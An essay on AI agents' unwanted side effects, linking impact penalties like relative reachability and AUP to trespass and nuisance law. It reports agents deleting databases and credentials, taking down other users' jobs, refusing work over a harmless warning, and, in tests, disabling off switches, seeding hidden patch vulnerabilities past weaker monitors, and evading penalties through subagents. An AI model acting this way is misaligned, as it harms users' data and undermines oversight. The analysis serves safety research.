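# What nuisance and trespass law teaches about acceptable side effects of AI agents

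## What is the side-effects problem, and why look to the law of neighbours?

The side-effects problem is how to get an AI agent to finish a task without making unwanted changes to things outside the task description. An agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task, such as running commands, moving files or making purchases. Designers often steer an agent with a reward function, a numerical score that they train or build it to maximise. A side effect is a change the agent causes that is neither part of its task nor covered by its reward function. Some side effects are harmless and a few are welcome, but it is hard to say beforehand which ones are acceptable. Courts have faced a version of this difficulty for centuries in trespass and nuisance disputes between neighbours.

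*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Suppose that the direct route takes ten seconds and the detour eleven, and that the robot scores slightly more for finishing sooner. Breaking the vase subtracts nothing from the score, so a robot that maximises the score breaks it to save one second, however valuable the vase is. Leaving something out of the reward has the same effect as giving it a value of zero. That is why Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. They also argued that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because the present state of a room or an office may already reflect what people want, so an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil it than improve it.

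### Lists and bans

Subtracting points for breaking the vase would protect only the vase. The robot might still short out a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of miniature test environments for agents, is based on the same observation. People who set a goal usually have safety conditions in mind that they never state, so an agent needs a general heuristic against side effects.

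Some effects would never make it onto a list. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The trouble came from a situation that the machine's design did not cover, and choosing a better goal than a clean floor would not have helped.

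Agents built on language models take their instructions in ordinary sentences, so the omission is now often in the request. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents harmless jobs such as tidying a directory of five files. Two of the files were rubbish. Another was a backup that looked stale but held the only copy of the credentials for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. The researchers also ran scenarios with and without a block of text stating what the agent had permission to do. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped with that text but did so 17.1% of the time without it, and the other agents and models in the comparison showed the same pattern. A list therefore helps, but users rarely write one, and a list that covered everything on a developer's machine would be far too long for a request to tidy a directory.

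Measuring task success does not reveal side effects either. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For instance, an agent asked only to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included a change the user had not authorised. That figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question as a breach. On clear requests the rate was 4.1%, which is still high for software that may handle hundreds of requests a day. The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals.

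The opposite remedy, a ban on all side effects, is even less workable, because a robot cannot cross a room without using electricity and wearing the carpet a little. Even standing still might violate a crude ban. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state would also try to prevent changes from every other source, including natural processes and other people. Designers of impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward according to how much it changes its surroundings, therefore try to limit change rather than eliminate it.

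Much milder caution already stops agents from finishing tasks. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs across 21 tasks after encountering the warning "Authentication is disabled". The warning came from the mock service behind the test and was no reason to stop. The same model proceeded normally after the same warning when it ran inside different software.

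Designers therefore need a way to sort effects that nobody listed. Amodei and colleagues hinted at where to look when they described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms that an activity imposes on people outside it. They noted that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Nuisance law deals with harms of this kind when they pass between neighbouring pieces of land.

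### Trespass and private nuisance

Trespass and nuisance are torts, civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue. The person who sues is the claimant (in the United States, the plaintiff), and the person sued is the defendant. Most of the rules are common law, which judges in England, the United States and many other countries have built up by deciding cases and following earlier decisions. Judges applied general tests to each activity that came before them, from tanneries to wind turbines, without a full list from any legislature of what a landowner may not do to the people next door.

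American common law differs from state to state, so lawyers there rely on the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practitioners, summarises the rules. Courts often follow the Restatements but do not have to. The Institute also revises them, and once its members approve a draft, it treats that draft as its current position, which lawyers may cite until the official version appears. The Restatement of property law is now at that stage, and it has critics. *Subsurface Trespass in the Restatement (Fourth) of Property* (Schremmer, 2025) appraises a draft that treats every entry below ground as an ordinary trespass, from a neighbour's foundations to substances injected deep into the rock, and offers an alternative account. A rule borrowed from a Restatement may therefore still be in dispute.

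Trespass to land means intentionally entering land that another person possesses, or causing an object to enter it, without permission. The claimant must prove each of these elements but need not show any damage. Only the entry has to be intentional, so a walker who mistakes a neighbour's field for their own still trespasses. A related tort covers interference with movable property, under somewhat different rules.

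Private nuisance usually involves no entry. The second Restatement of torts, quoted in Open Casebook's *Nuisance*, defines it as a "nontrespassory invasion" of someone's interest in using and enjoying their land. The UK Supreme Court's summary of *Fearn v Tate Gallery*, a 2023 judgment about a museum viewing platform that overlooked private flats, describes a nuisance as a use of land that wrongfully interferes with the ordinary use and enjoyment of neighbouring land. The claimant must have an interest in the affected land and show that an ordinary person would consider the interference substantial. The interference must also be wrongful, or "unreasonable" as American law usually puts it, and most of the argument in nuisance cases is about this requirement.

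A New Jersey case from 1959, *Sans v. Ramsey Golf & Country Club*, shows how trespass and nuisance differ. Ralph and Mitzi Sans lived beside a lake on a golf course. Starting at six in the morning, players walked to the third tees along a strip of land between the couple's back lawn and the water. The couple first sued for trespass, but they dropped that claim when it emerged that the club owned the strip, because golfers walking there were not entering the couple's land. The case went ahead as one of private nuisance, which, unlike the trespass claim, required evidence about how close the tees were to the house and how many golfers passed. The judges calculated from the club's own estimate of its busiest days that golfers might make 460 trips a day past the lawn. The trial court ordered the club to stop using the tees, and an appeal court upheld the order.

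Open Casebook observes that people can tell from the boundaries in a deed what counts as a trespass, without a judge's help, whereas nuisance is a flexible standard whose limits are harder to know in advance. This difference matters a great deal for an agent. In *Boyne v. Town of Glastonbury* (2008), a Connecticut appeal court explained that recent decisions separate the torts by the right at stake, which is exclusive possession for trespass and use and enjoyment for nuisance. The torts can overlap, since petrol that leaks into a neighbour's soil can interfere with both rights.

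### One set of servers, several teams

In a company whose teams all share the same servers, one team might tell an agent to speed up its nightly data job. The agent's reward is higher the sooner the job finishes, and it has two shortcuts. It could delete another team's folder to free space on the nearly full disk. It could also have its own job take most of the processors from midnight until four, which would delay the other teams' reports until after the start of the working day. Like the vase, the folder and the late reports are left out of the reward function.

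Deleting the folder resembles trespass because the files belong to someone else and the agent has no permission to touch them. An observer can establish both facts without knowing whether anyone still needed the files. Slowing the other jobs resembles nuisance because the agent harms the other teams while staying inside its own account and using processors it has permission to use.

Instructing an agent never to slow anyone down would not solve this, because on a busy machine every job slows the others. Open Casebook makes the same point about a smoky factory and the house beside it. The householder loses clean air if the factory's owner has a right to emit smoke, and the owner loses the use of the land if the householder can shut the factory down. The harms are reciprocal, and the old maxim that people should use their property so as not to injure their neighbours' doesn't settle which of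 them has to give way. The vase example doesn't show this difficulty, because nobody in that room has a competing use for a broken vase.

Something close to the server example has already happened. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a researcher had asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation on a server. The model did so in a way that took down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

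That incident is the trespass kind of side effect, as is most of what researchers have measured. Qu and colleagues and *Task Success Is Not Enough* both count actions the user did not authorise, and the latter explicitly leaves aside how much harm followed. An agent that kept to its permissions while delaying everyone else's work would pass both tests. So there is decent evidence about how often agents exceed their permissions, but those figures leave out the harm agents do while staying within them.

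### Conduct and liability

Law can help decide who is liable for harm an AI agent has caused, or it can help designers write rules for the agent to follow before it acts. The PocketOS incident of 2026 shows the difference. A coding agent in the Cursor editor, working in a staging environment (a copy of a system for trying out changes), deleted the company's live database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the founder of PocketOS blamed the cloud provider, Railway, more than Cursor. Railway's interface allowed destructive commands without confirmation and stored backups on the same volume as the original data. Many commenters thought PocketOS was just as much at fault. This dispute is about liability, and a court could settle who pays for the lost data without giving designers a rule for what the agent should have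 done before deleting it.

The other use of law concerns that moment. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, distinguish legal regulation, which places duties on the people who build and use AI, from what they call legal alignment, the design of AI systems that themselves operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They regard the two as complementary and say plainly that legal alignment is no substitute for holding developers liable. Their survey sorts the work into three pathways:

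- The content of law can serve as a target. A system would follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, and so would make no fraudulent claims when marketing a product.
- Methods of legal interpretation can guide a system's reasoning when its rules are ambiguous or a situation is new.
- Legal concepts and institutions can serve as a structural blueprint. Agency law, for example, limits the authority of people who act on another's behalf and sometimes obliges them to go back and ask.

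Using trespass and nuisance as a pattern for side effects belongs mainly to the third pathway. The first would give the agent on the shared servers very little guidance. One company owns all the machines, and a human engineer who slowed a colleague's report would commit no nuisance, so an agent could comply with nuisance law and still delay everyone's reports. The first pathway matters much more once an agent reaches into an outsider's systems, where property rights and criminal statutes apply. The law's structure might carry over to side effects, with a firm boundary around what belongs to others and a looser standard for harm that crosses no boundary. The second pathway matters when an agent has to apply a word like "unreasonable" to facts that no court has considered.

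Kolt and colleagues illustrate the third pathway with agency law, the fiduciary's duty of loyalty and shareholders' rights. All of these concern what someone owes to the people they serve. Side effects mostly fall on other people, who gave the agent no instructions and may not know it is running. Neighbours are in much the same position. They may have no contract with one another, but the law still has to settle what each must put up with.

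## How do impact penalties measure side effects?

An impact penalty makes every change cost something, whether or not anyone thought to list it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the form that most later proposals share. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ (a full description of where everything is), $a_t$ is the action the agent takes, and $r$ is the task reward. The term $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state of affairs with which the formula compares the result of the action. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how heavily that number counts. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for the weight, but most later papers use λ.)

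Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward rather than ban irreversible changes, because some tasks require them. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so a ban would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. With a penalty, the agent can still make the omelette because the reward for it is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs. A robot would still walk round a vase, because the reward for saving a second is smaller than the penalty for breaking it.

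The baseline is usually the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. A badly chosen baseline can, for example, lead an agent to finish its task and then undo it. The designer must also choose what $d$ should count. Adding up every difference from the baseline is the crudest option, and it treats pushing a box across the floor the same as wedging it in a corner where nobody can get it out. The two best-known measures depend instead on what the agent could still do afterwards.

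### Relative reachability

Relative reachability starts from how easily an agent can get from one state, $x$, to another, $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps an agent following π needs to get from $x$ to $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes distant states count for less. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

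An obvious penalty would be $1 - R$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase can then break ninety-nine more for free. Their own measure averages over all the states in the world:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

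$S$ is the set of all possible states, and $|S|$ is the number of states in it. For each state, the formula takes the reachability from the baseline, subtracts the reachability from the agent's current state, and counts the difference only if reachability has fallen. Gains elsewhere do not cancel losses, so an agent that destroys a vase is still penalized even if it has made just as many new states reachable.

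As a toy example, suppose that a room changes only in which of its vases are intact, that nobody can mend a vase, and that γ is 1. Breaking one vase puts half of all the possible arrangements out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second brings the total to 0.75, a third to 0.875, and so on towards 1. The penalty rises with the damage, but the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is still less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help here, but people would need to say what matters.

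Relative reachability can miss temporary harm. After the agent on the shared servers has hogged the processors for a night, every file is where it would have been, and the agent can reach nearly every state it could have reached otherwise. The penalty is close to zero unless the description of the state records when each of the other teams' reports arrived. Relative reachability therefore suits the trespass-like deletion of a folder much better than the nuisance-like delay.

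### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, put goals in the place of states. Besides the task reward $R$, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which are other goals that the agent is not pursuing. For each of them, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, then gives the agent

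$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects on each auxiliary goal, counting gains and losses alike. The denominator is the total of those prospects if the agent does nothing. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units in which the goals are written.

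Suppose the agent on the shared servers needs disk space and could delete an archive of last year's records. Its two auxiliary goals are compiling a weekly summary, which does not use the archive, and answering an auditor's questions, which does. If the agent does nothing, it could score 10 on each goal. If it deletes the archive, it could score 10 and 2. The change is 0 + 8 = 8, and dividing by 20, the combined score if it does nothing, gives a penalty of 0.4. Deletion earns a task reward of 1, so its total is 1 − 0.4λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. A slower route, clearing the agent's own temporary files, earns 0.7 and leaves both goals at 10, so its total is 0.7 for any λ. The weight needed to prevent deletion depends on the rewards, and here the agent prefers the slower route once λ exceeds 0.75. At 0.67, the default in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, it would still delete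 the archive, because deletion totals 0.732 and the slower route 0.7.

The vertical bars in the formula make the penalty count gains as well as losses. If the agent gave itself administrator access and its prospects on the audit rose from 10 to 18, the penalty would be the same 0.4. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects its designers to switch it off can achieve almost nothing by waiting, so disabling the switch improves its prospects on nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not count those improvements.

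The auxiliary goals do not have to include the one the designers wanted. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken equipment with everything the equipment could make. An action that interferes with many goals will probably also interfere with the one the designers wanted but failed to write down. Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary goal for each state and a penalty only for reducing the agent's ability to achieve those goals.

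AUP does not penalize a side effect that leaves the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals unchanged. In the example, it penalizes deleting the archive because the agent could have used the files for the audit. If the agent had permission to delete the files but not to read them, deleting them would not affect its performance on the audit and would carry no penalty, however much another team needed the records. An auxiliary goal that rewarded the archive's existence would lead AUP to penalize the deletion, and a random set of goals might include one. Some later proposals measure other people's prospects directly.

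### Tests in small worlds

The early experiments used gridworlds, in which an agent moves one square at a time across a few dozen squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer path leaves it recoverable. Krakovna and colleagues scored the safe path as 1 and the unsafe one as 0, then averaged the scores over 20 runs. Agents with no penalty or with the simple unreachability penalty scored 0, and agents with relative reachability or AUP scored close to 1. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of true performance. That is reasonable in a proof of concept, but a designer who had such a measure would have little need for an impact penalty.

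Turner and colleagues ran a wider comparison in five gridworlds. The AUP agent in the table below planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, and its auxiliary goals were random.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, losses only | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Bumping into a person | fail | pass | pass | pass |
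| Disabling its off switch | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The table is weaker evidence of a difference between the two measures than it seems. Relative reachability failed the switch test because it counted only losses, and the vase test because of its baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's choices on both points. One version of AUP, which learned by trial and error without a model of its world, failed the switch test by disabling the switch.

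In these experiments, five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate, which supports the idea that an agent's prospects on different goals rise and fall together. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Finishing ended the episode and reduced the agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal to zero, so the penalty was λ, which exceeded the reward of 1.

The worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* had dozens of states, while those in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) had billions. SafeLife's puzzles run on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and small disturbances can spread a long way. Agents trained on the task reward alone performed well but did a lot of damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four of these tasks. The agent earned reward for building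 grey patterns or removing red ones. The side-effect score measured how far the green patterns, which didn't affect the reward, ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

Random goals over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the goal's reward. The reward did not refer to green cells. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal and 3.9 million learning the task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. For comparison, the researchers also trained one agent with no penalty and another with a naive penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

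The results were mixed:

- In the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8% of the side effects of the agent without a penalty and earned slightly more reward.
- In a more crowded version of that task, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less.
- In the task of removing red cells, it matched the reward but avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. The naive penalty avoided many more.
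- In a world where new cells kept appearing at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward with 39% of the side effects. The agent with the naive penalty usually earned nothing.

The naive penalty limited damage well where the green patterns stayed still, because the agent caused almost every change there. It failed in the changing world, which is the study's best evidence for a subtler measure. Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, the reverse of the gridworld result, and Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation. They also tested the agents in the worlds where the agents had trained. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds, but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty.

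### A weight that adjusts itself

When Turner and colleagues raised the final penalty weight λ in SafeLife from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The usual way to choose the weight is to start so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the useful range can be very small, so a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that testers may not notice this, because some harms take time to appear.

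Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, stop looking for one right value and change λ while the system runs. In their method the main agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score $U(s,a)$. A set of overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other source of scores, also rates each action. One option is always a cautious baseline action, $a_0$, such as deferring to a person. The penalty keeps AUP's shape but replaces prospects on goals with the overseers' scores $q_i$:

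$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U - \lambda_t \Delta$ and then learns how much harm followed, as a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1. It updates the weight by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where α is the average loss the designer will tolerate and η is the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, a harmful step (a loss of 1) raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless steps cancel one harmful step, which is how the rate settles near one in twenty.

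The method comes with a guarantee. After step $t$, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight so high that the system always takes the baseline action. The reasoning is short. Above $\bar\lambda$ the system causes no losses, so λ can only fall, and it can never climb more than one adjustment past that level. But λ rises by η for every unit of loss in excess of α per step. A ceiling on λ is therefore a ceiling on the excess, and dividing a fixed excess by a growing number of steps makes it vanish. Nothing in this depends on which situations come up, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them.

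The bound depends on the baseline action being harmless and on the system finding out after each step how much harm it did. Overman and Bayati show that the bound loosens only gradually if that information is noisy or late. The overseers must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. If they all give a harmful action the same score as the baseline, no value of λ will exclude it.

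The larger of their two main experiments used 300 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal patch, and half the time the researchers secretly told it to hide a security hole in the thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, each seeing only four random files from the project. The minimal patch was the baseline.

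| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted hole | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to most of its targets, but it fixed far fewer bugs as a result. At a target of 5%, it fixed about half as many as it did with no penalty, and its fix rate was only 2.3 percentage points higher than if it had always submitted the minimal patch. The researchers had planted the security holes themselves, so they could tell the controller about every one. In ordinary use, a hole might not be discovered for months, if ever.

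The other main experiment, which is closer to the side-effects problem, used text-based adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, where players collect rewards and may lie, steal, trespass or vandalise. In one game, an agent without a penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. A target of 15% lowered the rate to 12.7% without reducing the reward, while a target of 5% lowered it to 6.2% but cut the reward from 54.0 to 39.5. In a second game, a target of 10% lowered the rate from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the reward.

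Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2, in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In summer their agent did less harm, 61 against 88, and spent less time standing still. In winter it explored almost twice as many squares but did more harm, 55 against 19. They consider this the right trade-off because winter is less dangerous. Over both seasons, however, their agent did slightly more harm, 116 against 107. These figures are weak evidence because they come from single runs of 70 steps, but they do show that the method targets a chosen rate of harmful steps rather than minimizing harm. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes, where a long-run average is of little use.

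### Can a penalty do without human values?

Impact penalties were attractive because nobody would have to tell the agent what people care about. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is possible. In their example, an agent running a chemical plant is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It will choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a high value makes the agent shut the plant and a low one leaves the risk of poison. Naiff and Goel take a more extreme case from Stuart Armstrong. If an AI system's actions nudge the Earth very slightly, the planets will be far from their expected positions in a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, that would be a far larger impact than killing everyone alive.

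AUP relies on random goals, and the gridworld and SafeLife results give some evidence that these are enough. But a gridworld contains little besides the crate, the person and the switch, so almost any random goal involves them. An office server holds millions of details that matter to nobody, and a random goal might well involve only those.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a theoretical reason to preserve many goals. He models the problem as a game in which the agent does not yet know its true goal, but a person will reveal it later. If the chance of that happening is $p$ at every step, the agent does best by maximising

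$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)]$$

with a somewhat heavier discount on the future. The first average is the immediate reward over all the goals the person might have in mind, and the second is how well the agent could do on each of them from its present position. An empty restaurant is in a similar situation when it prepares for a range of orders before any customer has arrived. The result explains what a penalty of this kind is for, and suggests that its weight should reflect how soon a correction is likely. It does not remove human values, since somebody has to say which goals are plausible. It also assumes that the person can always reveal the goal, whatever the agent does. Within the game, more ability is always better for the agent, and Turner acknowledges that a real agent might use that ability to prevent its own correction. AUP's penalty on gains guards against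 a danger that the game leaves out.

Naiff and Goel offer a more modest defence. They accept that impact depends on what people care about, but they think it may be easier to learn than human values as a whole. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good will agree that it is a big event. An agent that errs on the side of caution also loses only some usefulness. When people disagree about an act's impact, Naiff and Goel suggest treating it as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. That rule would stop the agent on the shared servers from running any job, since every job slows somebody down. But their general point seems right, and their proposal to train a model on human ratings of impact is practical. Nuisance law has always relied on such judgments through its appeal to the ordinary person.

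### Benefits that cost as much as harms

A measure that counts all change also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues note that if the agent at the chemical plant found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. Overman and Bayati's method has the same problem. A patch that every reviewer rates well above the minimal one receives the same penalty as a patch they all rate equally far below it.

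A designer could respond by counting only losses, but this caused a problem in the off-switch tests. With a baseline of doing nothing throughout, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for all change left it on. They also note that penalising all change can get in the way of improvements people want. A separate rule protecting the switch would let designers count only losses, but it would not stop the agent from gaining power in other ways.

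Even a penalty on gains has a loophole, because AUP measures what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel, again following Armstrong, describe an agent that builds a second agent, outside its control, to do the forbidden work. What the first agent can do barely changes, so it incurs almost no penalty. Persuading a person to do the work would have much the same effect. Penalties on losses do not have this loophole, but a powerful agent could do great damage and still keep all its own options open.

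### From small worlds to open ones

Exact relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is infeasible outside a gridworld. AUP needs only a few goals, but it still needs a good estimate of how well the agent could achieve each one. After the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues listed further limitations: some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing, and an agent may cause distant effects that never change its own ability to achieve goals. The late reports on the shared servers are an effect of that kind.

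Open environments are also sensitive to small disturbances. Lindner and colleagues argue that when any action eventually changes almost everything, every action looks like a large impact. The agent then either does nothing or has a λ too low to prevent real harm. Better forecasting would make this worse, because the agent could trace more of the consequences. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of two exact histories, but in 2021 they knew of no penalty that did so. Naiff and Goel warn that because the penalty relies on the agent's own predictions, the agent has a reason to adopt a model of the world in which its impact looks small.

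Some designers avoid the single weighted sum. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes an earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the task first, then reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than an agreed amount of task performance, called the slack. Choosing the slack is probably easier than choosing λ, but the method still lets the task come before everyone else's interests.

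*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have studied unrequested changes by language-model agents mostly by testing finished agents, and much less during training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that developers often use a different kind of penalty during training, which keeps a model close to its pretrained behaviour. This penalty limits how far the model's conduct drifts, but it does not directly measure what the model's actions do to a disk or a database. It also limits how useful the model can become.

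Neither relative reachability nor AUP has a term for ownership. Deleting the user's own archive incurs the same penalty as deleting another team's if the two deletions close off the same possibilities, and a large enough reward outweighs either penalty. In the worked example with λ at 1, the slower route scores 0.7 and deletion scores 0.6, so the agent takes the slower route. If a deadline raised the reward for deletion to 1.2, the agent would delete the archive.

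## Which acts are ruled out without weighing costs and benefits?

Where an impact penalty makes an action cost more, a hard constraint removes it from the agent's options altogether. The agent then looks for the action that gives

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{ok}}(s)} \big[\, r(s,a) - \lambda\, d(s,a) \,\big]$$

where $A_{\text{ok}}(s)$ contains only the actions that the constraint leaves open in state $s$, and $d$ is the impact of the action. If deleting the archive is outside that set, a deadline that raises the reward for deletion to 1.2 makes no difference, and nor would a reward of 1,000. The agent clears its own temporary files and earns 0.7.

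The agent cannot override a constraint for any reward, even when the constraint is mistaken, so the designer needs to constrain only acts that are nearly always wrong and that the agent can recognise before acting. Trespass to land is the closest equivalent in the law between neighbours. Once a court finds that someone intentionally entered land without authorisation, it does not usually ask whether the benefits of the entry outweighed the harm.

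### The elements of trespass

The draft Restatement (Fourth) of Property, as quoted by Schremmer, counts as trespass entering or staying on another's land without authorisation, and failing to remove an object that one has a duty to remove. An agent might do something similar by keeping a login open after its permission ran out, or by leaving a process running on another team's machine.

The claimant must possess the land but need not own it. The draft defines possession as effective control of a thing and an evident intention to keep others out, so a tenant can sue a trespasser. This definition helps with the servers that several teams share. Because the company owns every disk, a constraint based on ownership would not protect the teams from one another, whereas one based on possession would protect a folder that one team controls and has closed to the rest.

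A person can trespass without knowing it, for example by walking into the wrong field, but trespass still requires some intent. Under the American Law Institute's draft, the actor must intend to make contact with that piece of land or to send a person or object there, not just to move their body. Someone who throws a ball on purpose but doesn't mean it to reach the place where it lands lacks the necessary intent. Unlike the tort, criminal trespass usually also requires that the person knew they had no permission or recklessly disregarded the lack of it.

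The difference between aiming at a place and happening to end up there is useful to a designer. Almost any command has some tiny chance of damaging another team's files, so a ban on every action that might do so would leave the agent with nothing to do. The designer could instead allow actions below a certain level of risk, but would have to weigh costs and benefits to choose that level. The draft's rule covers only acts directed at a place, and for software the target usually appears in the command. An agent that orders the deletion of every old file on a disk has directed its command at all of them, including those it did not know were another team's. If an agent's ordinary job happens to crash the disk, the agent has not directed its command at those files, and lawyers would deal with the crash under negligence, the tort of carelessness.

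The draft treats permission as a defence, so the person who entered has the burden of proving it. A designer who copied this rule would require the agent to identify a permission before acting, and would not let it treat the absence of a prohibition as consent.

*Jacque v. Steenberg Homes*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 1997, is the standard example of liability without harm. Steenberg had to deliver a mobile home to a neighbour of Lois and Harvey Jacque. The company could either cross the Jacques' field or use a private road with a sharp bend and deep snow. The Jacques refused permission to cross, even when the company offered money. Its employees ploughed a path through the snow on the field and hauled the home across anyway.

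The field was unharmed, so the jury awarded one dollar in nominal damages, a token sum that marks the violation of a right. It also awarded $100,000 in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge struck out the larger award because the Jacques had suffered no loss to compensate. The Supreme Court restored it, reasoning that the harm was the violation of their right to keep people out, and that the sheriff's $30 penalty would not deter anyone who could save more than that by trespassing.

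An impact penalty would probably have allowed Steenberg's route. Once the snow had melted, every later state of the field was as reachable as before, so a relative reachability penalty would have been near zero, and the company saved a good deal of trouble. A court weighing costs and benefits might also have allowed it. But the Jacques had a reason for refusing that the delivery crew could not see in the snow. They had lost some land to neighbours through adverse possession, which can turn long use of land into ownership, and they were wary of letting anyone across.

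### The cost of information

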